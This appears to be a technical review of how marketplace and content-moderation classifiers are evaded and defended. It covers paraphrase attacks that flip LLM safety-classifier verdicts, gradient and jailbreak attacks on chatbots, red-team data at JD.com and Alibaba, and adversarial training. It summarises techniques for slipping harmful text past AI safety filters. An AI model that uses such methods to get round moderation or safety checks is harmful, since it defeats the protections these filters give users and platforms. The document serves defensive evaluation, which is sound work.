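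Ordinary accuracy did not reveal these differences in robustness. The smallest and largest Pythia models both classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly. A marketplace that compared two classifiers only on normal traffic could easily conclude that they were equally good.

Adding ten meaningless tokens to a three-word shopping query would swamp it and probably return the wrong products, so the attack is useful mainly for testing how stable a classifier's decisions are. Even that test needs a persistent attacker. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that models which score search results and chatbot answers can look misleadingly robust if the attacker gives up too early.

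Some attacks need more computing power against larger models. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) attacked Qwen2.5 chatbots with harmful requests and found that a gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computing power against the 7-billion-parameter version as against the smallest, which has half a billion. With another method, called JailBroken, the difference was only 2.8 times. The attacks succeeded about as often at every size. This is little help to a marketplace, because a shopper can think of "hot water jug" without using any computing power.

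Plain paraphrases are closer to what that shopper does. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six classifiers that check whether a chatbot's answer is safe. They had a language model rephrase each answer without changing its meaning and counted how often at least one rephrasing reversed the verdict. The table gives the results for answers the classifier had confidently judged unsafe.

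| Safety classifier | Smaller version reversed | Larger version reversed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard v3 (1 and 8 billion parameters) | 75% | 50% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1 (2 and 8 billion) | 36% | 60% |
| ShieldGemma (2 and 9 billion) | 53% | 39% |

Two families improved with size and one got worse. The percentages may be too high, because a single faulty paraphrase counts as a reversal and a fairly small model both wrote and checked the paraphrases. Still, rewording was much more likely to get an unsafe answer through than to get a safe one blocked. For every classifier, fewer than 1% of confidently safe answers had a paraphrase that it judged unsafe.

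Model size helps most clearly with typing errors. When *Evaluating Robustness* introduced errors at a rate of 10%, the smallest models in Google's Gemma family lost 9.9% of their performance and the largest lost 3.7%. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, larger models also needed fewer attacked examples during adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, though the training took more computing power.

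### Evasive listings on Chinese shopping sites

These experiments vary one thing at a time, usually on text that no seller or shopper wrote. In contrast, *EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,833 texts and 13,961 images from Chinese shopping sites, covering products for weight loss, height growth, men's and women's health, body shaping and general health. Chinese advertising law restricts what sellers may claim for such products, so sellers hint at forbidden claims with missing words, sound-alike characters, euphemisms and cropped pictures.

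The researchers tested 26 models. In the main test, each model received the rules for one product group and had to decide which rules, if any, a listing broke. Partial accuracy is the share of listings for which at least one of the model's categories matches the experts' answer. Full accuracy is the share for which the model chose exactly the same set of categories as the experts. In another version, the researchers merged overlapping rules and gave the model all 26 resulting categories at once. The table shows results for text.

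| Model | Partial, separate rules | Full, separate rules | Partial, merged rules | Full, merged rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 35.6% | 20.9% | 41.9% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 38.6% | 26.2% | 47.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 38.5% | 27.2% | 51.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 49.2% | 27.9% | 56.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.7% | 31.6% | 59.2% | 53.8% |
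| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.6% | 25.5% | 58.3% | 49.4% |
| Human experts | 69.3% | 57.0% | not given | not given |

With separate rules, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest partial accuracy of any model on text but trailed the human experts by almost 15 points. On images, the best model, Claude 3.7, reached 58.8% and the experts 69.2%. The experts didn't always agree with one another, so even a very good classifier would probably fall well short of 100%.

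The 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which Xu and colleagues attribute to Llama's limited Chinese. If they are right, the language of the pretraining text mattered more here than a tenfold difference in size. Within the Qwen family, where pretraining language is not a confounder, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters added almost 11 points of partial accuracy but less than one point of full accuracy.

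Qwen3 can answer directly or work through a problem first, but the extra reasoning made little difference to its partial accuracy. With reasoning switched on, the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 48.7% to 47.9%, and the largest version rose from 49.8% to 50.0%.

Merging the rules helped far more. It raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's score by 13 points, putting it above the 72-billion-parameter version with separate rules. Some of this gain may come from how the test is scored, because a model can no longer lose points for confusing two categories that have been merged. Even so, a marketplace with overlapping categories could try merging them before paying for a larger model.

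A sample of GPT-4o's mistakes on images supports this advice. In 79 of 100 errors, the model correctly identified the relevant detail but then failed to find the rule that applied or misinterpreted it, so the seller's disguise often wasn't the cause.

These scores are not detection rates, because a model that detects a violation but picks the wrong category gets no credit, even though a marketplace would still have blocked the listing. Xu and colleagues also removed every sample on which all their models agreed. This left out the easy cases, so accuracy across all listings should be higher.

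The models tested in *EVADE-Bench* also date from 2025 or earlier, so the human lead may well have shrunk. On a different test of disguised content, *Yuvion LLM* (2026) reports an average of 91.0% for the much newer Qwen3.5-122B and 93.1% for a safety-trained model with only 8 billion parameters.

Listings also differ from queries. A slimming product's listing makes claims that a model can compare with written rules, while a query such as "hot water jug" contains no claims to compare. Other collections of real evasive text cover more kinds of harm but consist of content that users posted, not searches. *EvoHarmBench* (2026), for example, has 5,002 samples from shopping, social media and local-service platforms.

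### Illicit pages on the dark web

A larger model may help more when a site needs to know what kind of prohibited goods are involved. *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models* (Tran, Nguyen and Wilson, 2026) compares fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion) with the much smaller BERT and with two older methods that mainly count words, a support vector machine and naive Bayes. The data were 4,178 pages in the DUTA10K collection from the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software.

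Each model first classified pages as illicit or lawful, then sorted them into 40 specific categories. The models differed most in macro-F1, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones.

| Model | Accuracy, 2 categories | Accuracy, 40 categories | Macro-F1, 40 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 89% | 74% | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 | 83% | 68% | 0.54 |
| BERT | 84% | 68% | 0.34 |
| Support vector machine | 90% | 72% | 0.44 |
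| Naive Bayes | 86% | 54% | 0.16 |

For the simple decision, the support vector machine did about as well as Llama at a fraction of the cost. They differed by one point, or about four of the 418 test pages. BERT did worse than its 84% score suggests. Its recall averaged over the two categories was 57%, while a model that gave every page the same label would score 50%.

With 40 categories, Llama and Gemma had much higher Macro-F1 scores than the other models. Their pretraining probably helped them with categories that had few labelled examples. The exact scores are imprecise because the 418 test pages average only about ten per category.

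Tran and colleagues did not test evasion, and the support vector machine's success is a poor guide to how well it would withstand it. A whole web page contains far more telltale words than a three-word query, and sellers on a hidden site may have less reason to avoid those words.

### How consistently the newest models answer

By late 2026, the best models made few mistakes on simple questions, but they could still get one version of a question right and another wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 groups of four closely related questions. The questions in a group required the same skill but might use different names or a different clause order.

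The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a group as passed only if a model answered all four versions correctly on four tries each. The same five models passed 85.8% of the groups on average. Many of the failures involved images. On text-only groups, which are more like search queries, the top nine models passed between 83% and 97% of the groups.

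Models mostly didn't fail all four versions in a group together, though they should tend to if they lacked a skill. If failures on different versions were unrelated, a model would pass *p*⁴ of the groups, where *p* is its chance of answering one version correctly four times in a row. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, *p* was 93.8%, which gives an expected pass rate of 77.4%. The actual rate was 80.5%. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had a problem with only one version.

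So a marketplace can learn little about how a model will handle the next rewording of "kettle" by testing a few others. A large model might correctly flag "water boiler", "hot water jug" and "tea water heater" but miss a fourth phrase that looks no harder, and its designers would have trouble predicting which one.

Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one group, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, compared with only 11 wrong answers on the other three versions combined. If search queries behave similarly, a wording that gets past one marketplace's classifier is more likely than average to get past another's, even if the sites use different models.

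In 8% of wrong answers, familiarity led the model to solve a well-known puzzle without noticing that the question had changed it, or to accept a false premise. A classifier trained on thousands of kettle searches could similarly mistake "kettle descaler" for a search for a kettle.

The exam overstates how often models fail at simple tasks, because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. Its top scores may also overstate how well models cheap enough for marketplace search would do, because those scores came from expensive models running at high reasoning settings. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which are small and fast, passed only 25.6% and 18.6% of the groups, even with reasoning turned up.

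## Training on adversarial examples

If a marketplace bans kettles and its query classifier misses "hot water jug", developers can add the phrase to the training data with the label "kettle". Adversarial training does this systematically. Developers search for rewordings that fool the current model, train the model on them with the correct labels, and search again. The method clearly helps against rewordings like those in the training data, but much less against other kinds. The evidence comes from studies of online comments, text messages, stories and chatbot requests. None of these studies used adversarial training on a marketplace's query classifier.

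### The worst allowed rewording

Ordinary training looks for the model settings that give the lowest average loss on the training queries. Adversarial training looks for the settings that give the lowest average loss on the worst rewordings of those queries:

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [max over *x′* in *A*(*x*) of loss(*x′*, *y*, θ)]

Here *x* is a query, *y* its correct label, θ the model's adjustable numbers and *A*(*x*) the set of allowed rewordings. The maximum represents an attacker who knows the model and picks the rewording it handles worst. The minimum represents a developer who then adjusts the model to handle that rewording better.

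The main difficulty is choosing *A*(*x*). If it contains only typos, the model never trains on "hot water jug". If it contains "kitchen things", which no longer means a kettle, the model learns to block people who want pans. Researchers who work on images can allow any change too small for a person to notice. That rule doesn't work for words, because changing a single letter can change the meaning, as with "kettle" and "nettle".

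Nobody can try every rewording either, so developers approximate the search, and the methods below differ mainly in how they do it.

### One training round on a kettle query

The simplified classifier that adds up a number for each token illustrates one round of adversarial training. It scores "electric kettle" at 0.97, and its loss on a kettle query is −ln(score). In this example, the developers allow only one-character typos. "Elektric kettle" still scores 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. "Electric ketle" scores 0.60, for a loss of 0.51, so the search picks it as the worst case.

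Training then multiplies (1 − score) by a step size and adds the result to the number for each token in the misspelled query. With a step size of 1, far larger than developers would use, "electric", "ket" and "le" each gain 0.40. The table shows the effect on four queries, assuming that "jug" starts at −0.5 and "toothbrush" at −3.

| Query | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| electric kettle | 0.97 | 0.98 |
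| electric ketle | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| electric jug | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| electric toothbrush | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the marketplace now blocks "electric ketle". It still passes "electric jug", which shares only one token with the typo. The toothbrush's score also rises slightly, and it could rise a lot after many such rounds. Developers prevent this by including ordinary queries in every round. These queries push the number for "electric" back down, so more of the gain stays on "ket" and "le".

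### Shifting the embedding

The cheapest search doesn't produce any text. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), which brought adversarial training to text classifiers, points out that nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, whereas an embedding is a list of numbers and can move as little as one likes. The method therefore moves the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss fastest. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* (2020) describes the same step. If *v* holds the embeddings of the words and *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to *v*, then

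*v*\* = *v* + ε × *g* / ‖*g*‖

where ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient and ε sets the size of the shift. The model then trains on *v*\* with the original label.

In a classifier that multiplies the embedding by a weight vector, this shift lowers the total for a kettle query by exactly ε times the length of that vector. If ε is 1 and the weight vector has length 2, the total for "electric kettle" falls from 3.5 to 1.5 and its score falls from 0.97 to 0.82, and training then raises the score again.

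The shift takes one extra calculation per query, and a small shift is unlikely to make the label wrong. But *v*\* usually doesn't correspond to any real words, and the method covers only points very close to each training query. "Hot water jug" is probably too far from "electric kettle" to be covered.

A variant called virtual adversarial training needs no labels. It finds the shift that changes the model's prediction most and trains the model to keep its prediction the same despite that shift. A marketplace has plenty of unlabelled queries, which makes the method attractive, but like Amazon's self-training, it can make the classifier more confident in its mistakes.

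### Automatic edits

Programs can also edit the text itself, for instance by inserting characters or replacing words. These edits take little compute, and the classifier trains on text that someone could type.

Some programs use the gradient to choose the edit. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) attacked toxic-language classifiers by shifting the embeddings and then replacing them with those of real tokens, using BERT to suggest substitutes. In one of their examples, changing "observations" to "terms" got an insult past the classifier. The text still contained the insult, so "toxic" was still the correct label.

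Word replacement is riskier in a three-word search. A program that replaces "kettle" with "toaster" will fool the classifier, but the query now names a different product, so a person or another model has to check that the label still applies before the example goes into training.

### People who try to fool the model

People can find rewordings that no editing program would produce. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired 20 annotators for four months to write text that would fool a RoBERTa-based hate-speech classifier. They retrained the classifier after each of the first three rounds, so the annotators faced a stronger one each time. The project produced 41,255 entries.

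From the second round on, half of the entries came from "contrast sets". Annotators made these by changing an existing entry just enough to reverse its correct label, much as adding "descaler" turns "electric kettle" into an ordinary query.

| Round | All entries misjudged | Hateful entries missed | Harmless entries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 49.2% | 64.6% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
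| 3 | 27.8% | 35.1% | 20.5% |
| 4 | 27.7% | 31.7% | 23.7% |

The total halves, but most of the improvement after the second round is in false alarms. The share of hateful entries that the classifier missed was slightly higher in the fourth round than in the second. (The paper's text swaps the figures for hateful and harmless entries, but the number of entries of each kind shows that its table, used here, is right.)

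The rounds are hard to compare for two reasons. The annotators became more skilled and began to imitate real hateful posts, which hides some of the model's progress. They also wrote the contrast sets without checking whether the model misclassified them, which probably lowered the error rates from the second round on and made the progress look larger than it was.

Results were better on a separate test called HateCheck, where accuracy rose from 60% for the original classifier to 95% for the last one. The second classifier, trained on first-round entries with no contrast sets, caught 91% of the hateful examples but judged only 67% of the harmless ones correctly, which was worse than before the adversarial training. The last classifier caught 95% of the hateful examples and judged 93% of the harmless ones correctly. Vidgen and colleagues warn that they had given annotators a list of tricks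 much like those in HateCheck, so the test wasn't fully independent.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how long it takes a person to fool a classifier. The classifier screened sentences from a story generator and was meant to reject any in which a character got hurt. Contractors wrote harmful sentences while watching the classifier's score, and could submit a sentence if its score fell below 0.05. Some contractors also had a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

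Before adversarial training, a contractor needed an average of 20 minutes to find a sentence that the classifier got wrong, or 13 minutes with the tool. After three rounds of adversarial training, it took 44 minutes, or 26 with the tool. The total number of training examples stayed constant, so the improvement came from the kind of examples used.

The value of those extra minutes to a marketplace depends on who spends them. A casual shopper might give up, but a seller who finds a phrase that gets past the classifier can pass it on to a thousand customers, so doubling the seller's effort adds only seconds per customer.

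Tests on ordinary text didn't show the improvement. Ziegler and colleagues had set such a low threshold for rejecting sentences that every version of the classifier missed only two or three of 2,447 injurious ones. The classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, which was acceptable because the generator could write replacements. A marketplace classifier with that false alarm rate would block about a quarter of harmless searches.

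### Rewordings by a language model

Language models can generate more examples from the ones that people write. In one of their three rounds, Ziegler and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3 to paraphrase the contractors' sentences. They kept only the paraphrases that the classifier failed to reject, and continued until they had five to ten for each original sentence.

Human labellers then judged only 21% of the paraphrases in the training set injurious, compared with 46% of the contractors' own examples. The filter may explain much of the difference, because it keeps any paraphrase that gets past the classifier, whether the paraphrase disguises the injury or no longer describes one.

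The kettle marketplace would have the same problem. If a language model rewrites "electric kettle" as "hot water jug" and "kitchen appliance", both may pass the classifier, but only the first is a good example of a missed kettle query. Newer models paraphrase much better than GPT-3, so they should produce fewer unusable rewordings. Someone still has to check that each rewording keeps the meaning and, for a search, that it finds the product.

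### Three defences on toxic comments

Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained BERT and RoBERTa on Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people, and on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups written by GPT-3. They compared gradient training, which shifted embeddings as described above, with two alternatives. Augmentation added one adversarial text to the training data for every three ordinary ones. The other defence required no retraining and switched off two of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that compute how the tokens in a text relate to one another.

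Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary text, then accuracy on adversarial text.

| Model and data | No defence | Gradient training | Augmentation | Two heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9%, 0% | 95.0%, 42.7% | 88.7%, 65.8% | 94.7%, 66.0% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5%, 0% | 94.9%, 69.0% | 83.6%, 59.1% | 93.9%, 73.1% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3%, 0.2% | 83.2%, 35.0% | 82.9%, 45.3% | 81.4%, 29.1% |
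| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2%, 0% | 86.9%, 38.7% | 86.5%, 58.9% | 85.5%, 29.8% |

On Jigsaw, switching off two attention heads looks best. Augmentation does about as well for BERT but lowers ordinary accuracy by 6.1 points. On ToxiGen, augmentation is clearly best and head suppression is worst. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to a single head doing much of the classifying on Jigsaw, which the attack exploits, whereas many heads contribute on ToxiGen.

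The table's scores of about 0% for undefended models overstate their vulnerability, because each model's adversarial test set contains only texts on which the attack had already fooled that model. The attack succeeded on 67.9% of the 7,400 Jigsaw texts against BERT and on 32.6% against RoBERTa.

The same choice probably makes the defences look stronger than they are. The adversarial texts were aimed at the original models, and the paper doesn't describe a new attack on the retrained ones. Someone trying to evade a retrained model would look for that model's weaknesses. The 42.7% is therefore evidence that gradient training fixed many known mistakes, but it doesn't measure the share of a determined person's attempts that the training would stop.

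Gradient training was also unstable on Jigsaw. BERT reached its 42.7% after the third of ten passes through the data, then fell to 10.9% after the fourth. RoBERTa fell from 69.0% to 12.4% between its first and second passes. BERT's accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed, so a marketplace that tracked only that accuracy would have missed BERT's drop.

Most of the adversarial Jigsaw texts were harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, and only about 8% were toxic. Furniturewala and Zubiaga repeated the test of head suppression with different proportions of toxic texts. Switching off the heads raised BERT's adversarial accuracy by 66.5 points when 10% of the texts were toxic, but by only 7.3 points when 90% were. The BERT results fall almost on a straight line, and extending it to an entirely toxic test set gives a gain of about zero. The same calculation for RoBERTa gives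 a similar result.

So switching off these heads seems to make the classifier label less text as toxic, whether or not it is. On unaltered text that was 90% toxic, switching them off lowered accuracy by 18.6 points for BERT and 36.9 for RoBERTa. Although this method has the best results in the Jigsaw rows, it is a poor defence for a marketplace that wants to catch disguised requests.

RoBERTa on ToxiGen is the most useful row for this purpose, because about 45% of its attacked texts were toxic. Augmentation did best there, at 58.9%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. On Jigsaw, however, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.1 points. If a query classifier lost that much accuracy entirely through false alarms, it would wrongly block about 61,000 more searches per million.

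### Red-team data at JD.com

The shopping company JD.com used adversarial training on its search assistant, and the average attack success rate fell from 16.7% to 13.7%. However, the test covered the assistant's answers, not query classification.

Zhai and colleagues prepared the safety data in two steps. JD.com's security and compliance team first reviewed and edited 10,000 examples of safe behaviour in high-risk areas. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model on 1,000 human-annotated examples and used it to write 10,000 deceptive requests with more than 20 techniques. The assistant answered these requests, and the security team corrected the answers before adding them to the training data. The 20,000 examples made up a fifth of the data for this stage of training.

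To find out what each part contributed, Zhai and colleagues left parts out and retrained.

| Version of the assistant | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5 model | 16.7% |
| Full training | 13.7% |
| Without the 10,000 red-team examples | 15.3% |
| Without any safety data | 16.2% |
| Without the added network layers | 15.5% |
| With raw product data instead of written descriptions | 15.2% |

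The red-team examples appear to account for about half of the improvement. But leaving out the extra layers, which Zhai and colleagues added mainly to store product knowledge, hurt performance slightly more than leaving out the red-team examples. Either general knowledge of the shop's products also helps the model recognise bad requests, or the measurements vary by a point or so between training runs. The paper gives no margins of error to show which explanation is right.

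Training on adversarial examples helped much less in some categories than in others. The attack success rate fell from 19.6% to 11.1% for religious topics but only from 12.0% to 11.6% for discriminatory speech, and it rose from 13.9% to 14.1% for requests that infringe someone's rights. A marketplace that adopts this training should check each category of banned goods separately, because the average can improve even when some categories do not.

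### Alibaba's Yuvion models

*Yuvion LLM* describes a larger effort, in which Alibaba's security researchers further trained two general models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, in stages. They first used text about safety policies, types of violation and known evasions, then labelled tasks that included disguised harmful text. Next they used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to the same case and training favours those that score above the group's average. Only one version went through the last stage, which taught it to use tools such as search.

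The researchers tested the models on advertising that lures users elsewhere, gambling and fraud, abuse, pornography, and spam. They used a fixed test, made up mostly of standard wordings, and an adaptive test, in which an automated attacker keeps rewriting harmful text to get it past the model. The adaptive test score is the share of rewrites that succeed multiplied by a score for how well they keep their meaning, so lower scores are better for the model. If 30% of the rewrites got through and kept 70% of their meaning, the score would be 21%.

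| Model | Fixed test, F1 without spam | Fixed test, F1 with spam | Adaptive test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1 | 77.0 | 34.4% |
| Yuvion-8B | 93.1 | 82.8 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1 | 82.4 | 27.7% |
| Yuvion-32B | 94.2 | 86.8 | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.5 | 85.2 | 22.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 79.4 for the adaptive test is 100 minus 20.6, not an accuracy. Because the meaning score can't exceed 100%, at least a fifth of the rewrites must have got past Yuvion-32B.

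Both Yuvion models do better than the models they started from. Yuvion-32B leads GPT-5.4 by a wide margin on the fixed test when spam is excluded, but by less than two points on the adaptive test. The gains vary by category. Compared with Qwen3-32B, the adaptive test result fell from 35.3% to 16.8% for pornography, but only from 17.5% to 16.7% for abuse. On spam in the fixed test, training lowered the F1 score from 75.7 to 57.2, which the researchers attribute partly to an unclear boundary between spam and ordinary shop messages.

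Alibaba built Yuvion, both tests and the attacking program. The training data and the tests include the same broad kinds of disguise, such as sound-alikes, inserted symbols and coded expressions, so the tests may suit Yuvion better than its competitors. The comparison with Qwen3 also reflects all of Alibaba's changes together. The researchers tested the model without safety knowledge and tool training, but not without the adversarial examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from those examples.

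Yuvion-32B wrongly flagged only 0.18% of harmless chatbot requests, compared with 2.91% for Qwen3-32B. On the kettle marketplace, with 90% recall, that false alarm rate would give a precision of 33%, compared with 8% at a rate of 1%. However, the test requests were general instructions, which are probably easier to recognise as harmless than a search like "glass water jug".

### Old tricks and new ones

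Adversarial training helps a model recognize new rewordings, but how much depends on how closely they resemble the ones it was trained on. The evidence partly supports the common objection that this training only teaches a model the rewordings someone has already found, while evaders move on to others.

Text messages are the closest thing to search queries in these experiments because they are short. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compared a BERT spam detector trained on only one kind of attack, character insertion, with a detector trained on the full range of attacks. The two were at most 2.3 points apart on five other attacks of the same general kind, but 4.0 points apart when the attack reordered the text and 19.8 points apart when it used look-alike characters.

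In a test of 300 messages, 2.3 points is about seven messages and 19.8 points is about 59. The result suggests that a marketplace may not need an example of every possible typo. The weakness on look-alike characters matters less than it seems, because normalisation can convert them before the text reaches the classifier.

Tamber and colleagues found a similar limit in models that score search results and chatbot answers. Training on word swaps or gradient shifts made the models harder to fool with swaps, and stronger training helped more, but it did not reliably help when an attacker inserted extra content. In models that score chatbot answers, training on inserted content also protected against swaps. The models could become more robust without getting worse at their ordinary tasks. In a search box, the closest equivalent to inserted content is padding a query with innocent words, which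 a marketplace would have to train for separately.

Results from Bangla text classifiers are more encouraging. In *destroR* (2025), training against one attack also lowered the success of others, and training on all the attacks together never did worse than training on one. But the researchers did not measure the classifiers before adversarial training under the same conditions, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

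The hate-speech project provides a more realistic test because its annotators changed their methods from round to round. Training on first-round entries doubled the classifier's F1 score on other first-round entries, from 45 to 90. On entries from later rounds, which had not yet been written, the score fell from 66 to 63 for the third round and stayed at 61 for the fourth. Testing on first-round entries alone would have missed this lack of improvement against later methods.

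Adding the second round's entries to the training data raised the F1 score to 77 on third-round entries and 75 on fourth-round ones, although the classifier had trained on neither. For the second round, Vidgen and colleagues had given annotators a list of varied tricks, introduced contrast sets, and counted each new example a hundred times in training. Any of these changes may have helped, but the varied tricks and contrast sets are the most likely reasons, since both make it harder for a model to rely on a few telltale words.

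Ziegler and colleagues found that examples which fooled their final classifier fooled the earlier versions about as often. These examples therefore mostly exploited old weaknesses that nobody had found, not new ones created by the training. This is a reason to keep searching for weaknesses, because each repair seems to remove one without creating another.

Searching doesn't help with a coded term that many people use innocently, such as "blue scarf". If the training data contain that query 200 times, once with the label "kettle", the usual loss is lowest when the model gives the query a score of 0.005 for that label. To raise the score to 0.80, developers would have to count the coded example 796 times.

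### Examples in a marketplace's own logs

A marketplace can collect some adversarial examples from its own shoppers, who type them every day. To improve product search, Zhai and colleagues mine JD.com's search sessions for corrected or reworded queries and for the steps from a query to a purchase. The same records could help train a query classifier.

The most promising sessions start with a blocked query and end with a click on a product the site should have removed. Suppose a shopper types "electric kettle", gets a warning, types "hot water jug" and clicks on a listing that moderators later identify as a kettle. The click shows that the rewording kept its meaning and found the product, two things automatic rewrites often get wrong. If 10,000 sessions in a month include a blocked kettle query followed by one that passes, and 600 of those lead to a click on a listing that moderators later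 remove, reviewers can start with the 600.

The logs also supply ordinary queries for contrast. When shoppers type "glass water jug" and buy a glass jug, their queries provide harmless examples that should keep the classifier from blocking every search for a jug. Without these examples, adding "hot water jug" to the training data could have the same effect as the first round had on the hate-speech classifier, which caught more hateful text but also wrongly flagged more harmless text.

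Vidgen and colleagues found that their classifier did well when the same annotators wrote the training and test entries, but much worse on entries from people whose writing was not in the training data. A marketplace should therefore test on queries from shoppers whose queries were not used in training. It should also test on newer wordings, for example by training on queries up to the end of June and testing on wordings that first appear in July. If recall is 85% on the old wordings and 50% on the new ones, the 50% is the better estimate of how the classifier will handle future rewordings.

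*Yuvion LLM* describes an ongoing version of this process. Alibaba collects corrections from human reviewers, evasions from its business traffic and attacks by another model, and uses successful evasions in the next round of reinforcement learning. The researchers write that each cycle makes the model strictly harder to evade, but they publish no results for individual cycles and acknowledge that new kinds of evasion may still get through.

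Retraining may be too slow for wordings that last only a few days, so a marketplace could blacklist the exact phrase immediately and use retraining to catch its variants. Logs also omit the most successful evasions. A shopper who types "hot water jug" on the first try triggers no warning, and if moderators never recognise the listing as a kettle, the session looks like an ordinary jug purchase.

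## Checks added when a query is classified

Retraining a classifier takes time and helps most with rewordings that someone has already found. A marketplace can also run extra checks on each query as it arrives, for example by rephrasing "hot water jug" in several ways and classifying every version. This can catch wordings that nobody has recorded, as long as their ordinary meaning is still related to the product. Researchers have tested such checks mainly on social media posts rather than marketplace queries.

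### Classifying paraphrases along with the query

Chai and colleagues built a defence in which a language model paraphrases an incoming text several times. A classifier scores the original and each paraphrase, and the system flags the text if the average score is above a threshold. They used an open model, Meta's Llama, because many of the more advanced models restrict their answers about harmful content.

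Suppose the query "hot water jug" scores only 0.2 on the kettle marketplace, and the language model writes five paraphrases.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| hot water jug (the shopper's query) | 0.2 |
| electric boiling jug | 0.8 |
| jug that heats water | 0.7 |
| kettle for tea | 0.9 |
| boiling water jug | 0.6 |
| water boiler | 0.8 |

The scores add up to 4.0, so the average is 0.67. The marketplace flags the query with a threshold of 0.5 but would not with the 0.80 used in the earlier examples, so a site that switches to averages has to choose a new threshold.

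The method assumes that a reworded text keeps its original meaning, because otherwise it would be useless to the person who wrote it. It also assumes that the classifier recognises the plain wording and does well on varied text in general, because otherwise nobody would need to reword anything. If both assumptions hold, the classifier will usually classify a paraphrase of a disguised query correctly.

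A simpler rule would block the query if any of the six versions scored above the threshold, but it could produce up to six times as many false alarms. On the kettle marketplace, a rise in the false alarm rate from 0.01% to 0.06% would cut precision from 90% to 60%. Averaging reduces the effect of one odd paraphrase, but the system still blocks anyone who types "hot water jug" to find an insulated jug.

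### A lower bound, and what it leaves out

Chai and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance of a correct decision. Let *N* be the number of paraphrases, σ² the variance of the scores (how widely they spread) and δ the distance between the expected score and the threshold. Then

chance of a correct decision ≥ 1 − σ² / ((*N* + 1) × δ²)

The average of *N* + 1 independent scores has a variance of σ² / (*N* + 1), so it varies less as *N* grows. The decision is wrong only if the average differs from its expected value by at least δ. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of this.

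In the example, the six scores have a variance of 0.052 and their average is 0.167 above the threshold. If those figures are typical of all paraphrases of this query, the bound is 69%. With eleven paraphrases it would be 84%.

The proof needs two conditions. The first is that the scores are independent. But paraphrases of one query share words, and the same classifier scores them all, so it will often make the same mistake on several of them. If the correlation between scores were 0.5, the bound in this example could not rise above 6%, however many paraphrases were used.

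The expected score must also be on the correct side of the threshold. Chai and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than random guessing, but a classifier that does so overall can still be wrong about a particular meaning. The formula uses only the distance δ, so it gives the same number when the expected score is on the wrong side, but that number is then a lower bound on the chance of a mistake.

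A coded term causes this problem. If sellers use "blue scarf" to mean a kettle and the language model fails to detect this meaning, the paraphrases will be phrases like "navy scarf" and "blue woollen scarf". These all keep the meaning hidden and score close to zero, so adding them increases the system's confidence that the shopper wants a scarf.

### Several detectors with different weights

The full system's five detectors are BERT and four related models. With five paraphrases, each post gets 30 scores, six from each detector. Under the same assumptions, five independent detectors with equal variance would raise the bound in the example from 69% to 94%.

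Real detectors aren't independent. Chai and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which examples written to fool one kind of neural network also fooled a BERT classifier 90.2% of the time. A phrase that gets past one detector may therefore get past several.

Some of the 30 scores deserve more trust than others, so the system uses a weighted average. It measures how much each detector's scores vary across the versions of a post, and how much the detectors disagree about each version. Higher variance means a lower weight. The reasoning comes from an identity that holds for any set of scores:

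average squared error = variance + (average score − correct label)²

For a kettle query whose correct label is 1, one detector scores three versions 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and another scores them 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Both average 0.7, so the last term is 0.09 for each. The first detector has no variance and an error of 0.09, while the second has a variance of 0.06 and an error of 0.15.

This works only if the detectors have similar averages. A detector that scored every version 0.1 would look steady but be badly wrong. Chai and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the five detectors' averages on their data. That reasonably supports using the method on posts like theirs, but it doesn't rule out a kind of product on which one detector is consistently wrong.

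The variances only set the starting weights, and their effect is fairly mild, since the formula can reduce a detector's typical weight, or a version's weight, by a factor of at most about 2.7. A small neural network then learns from labelled examples how to adjust the weights.

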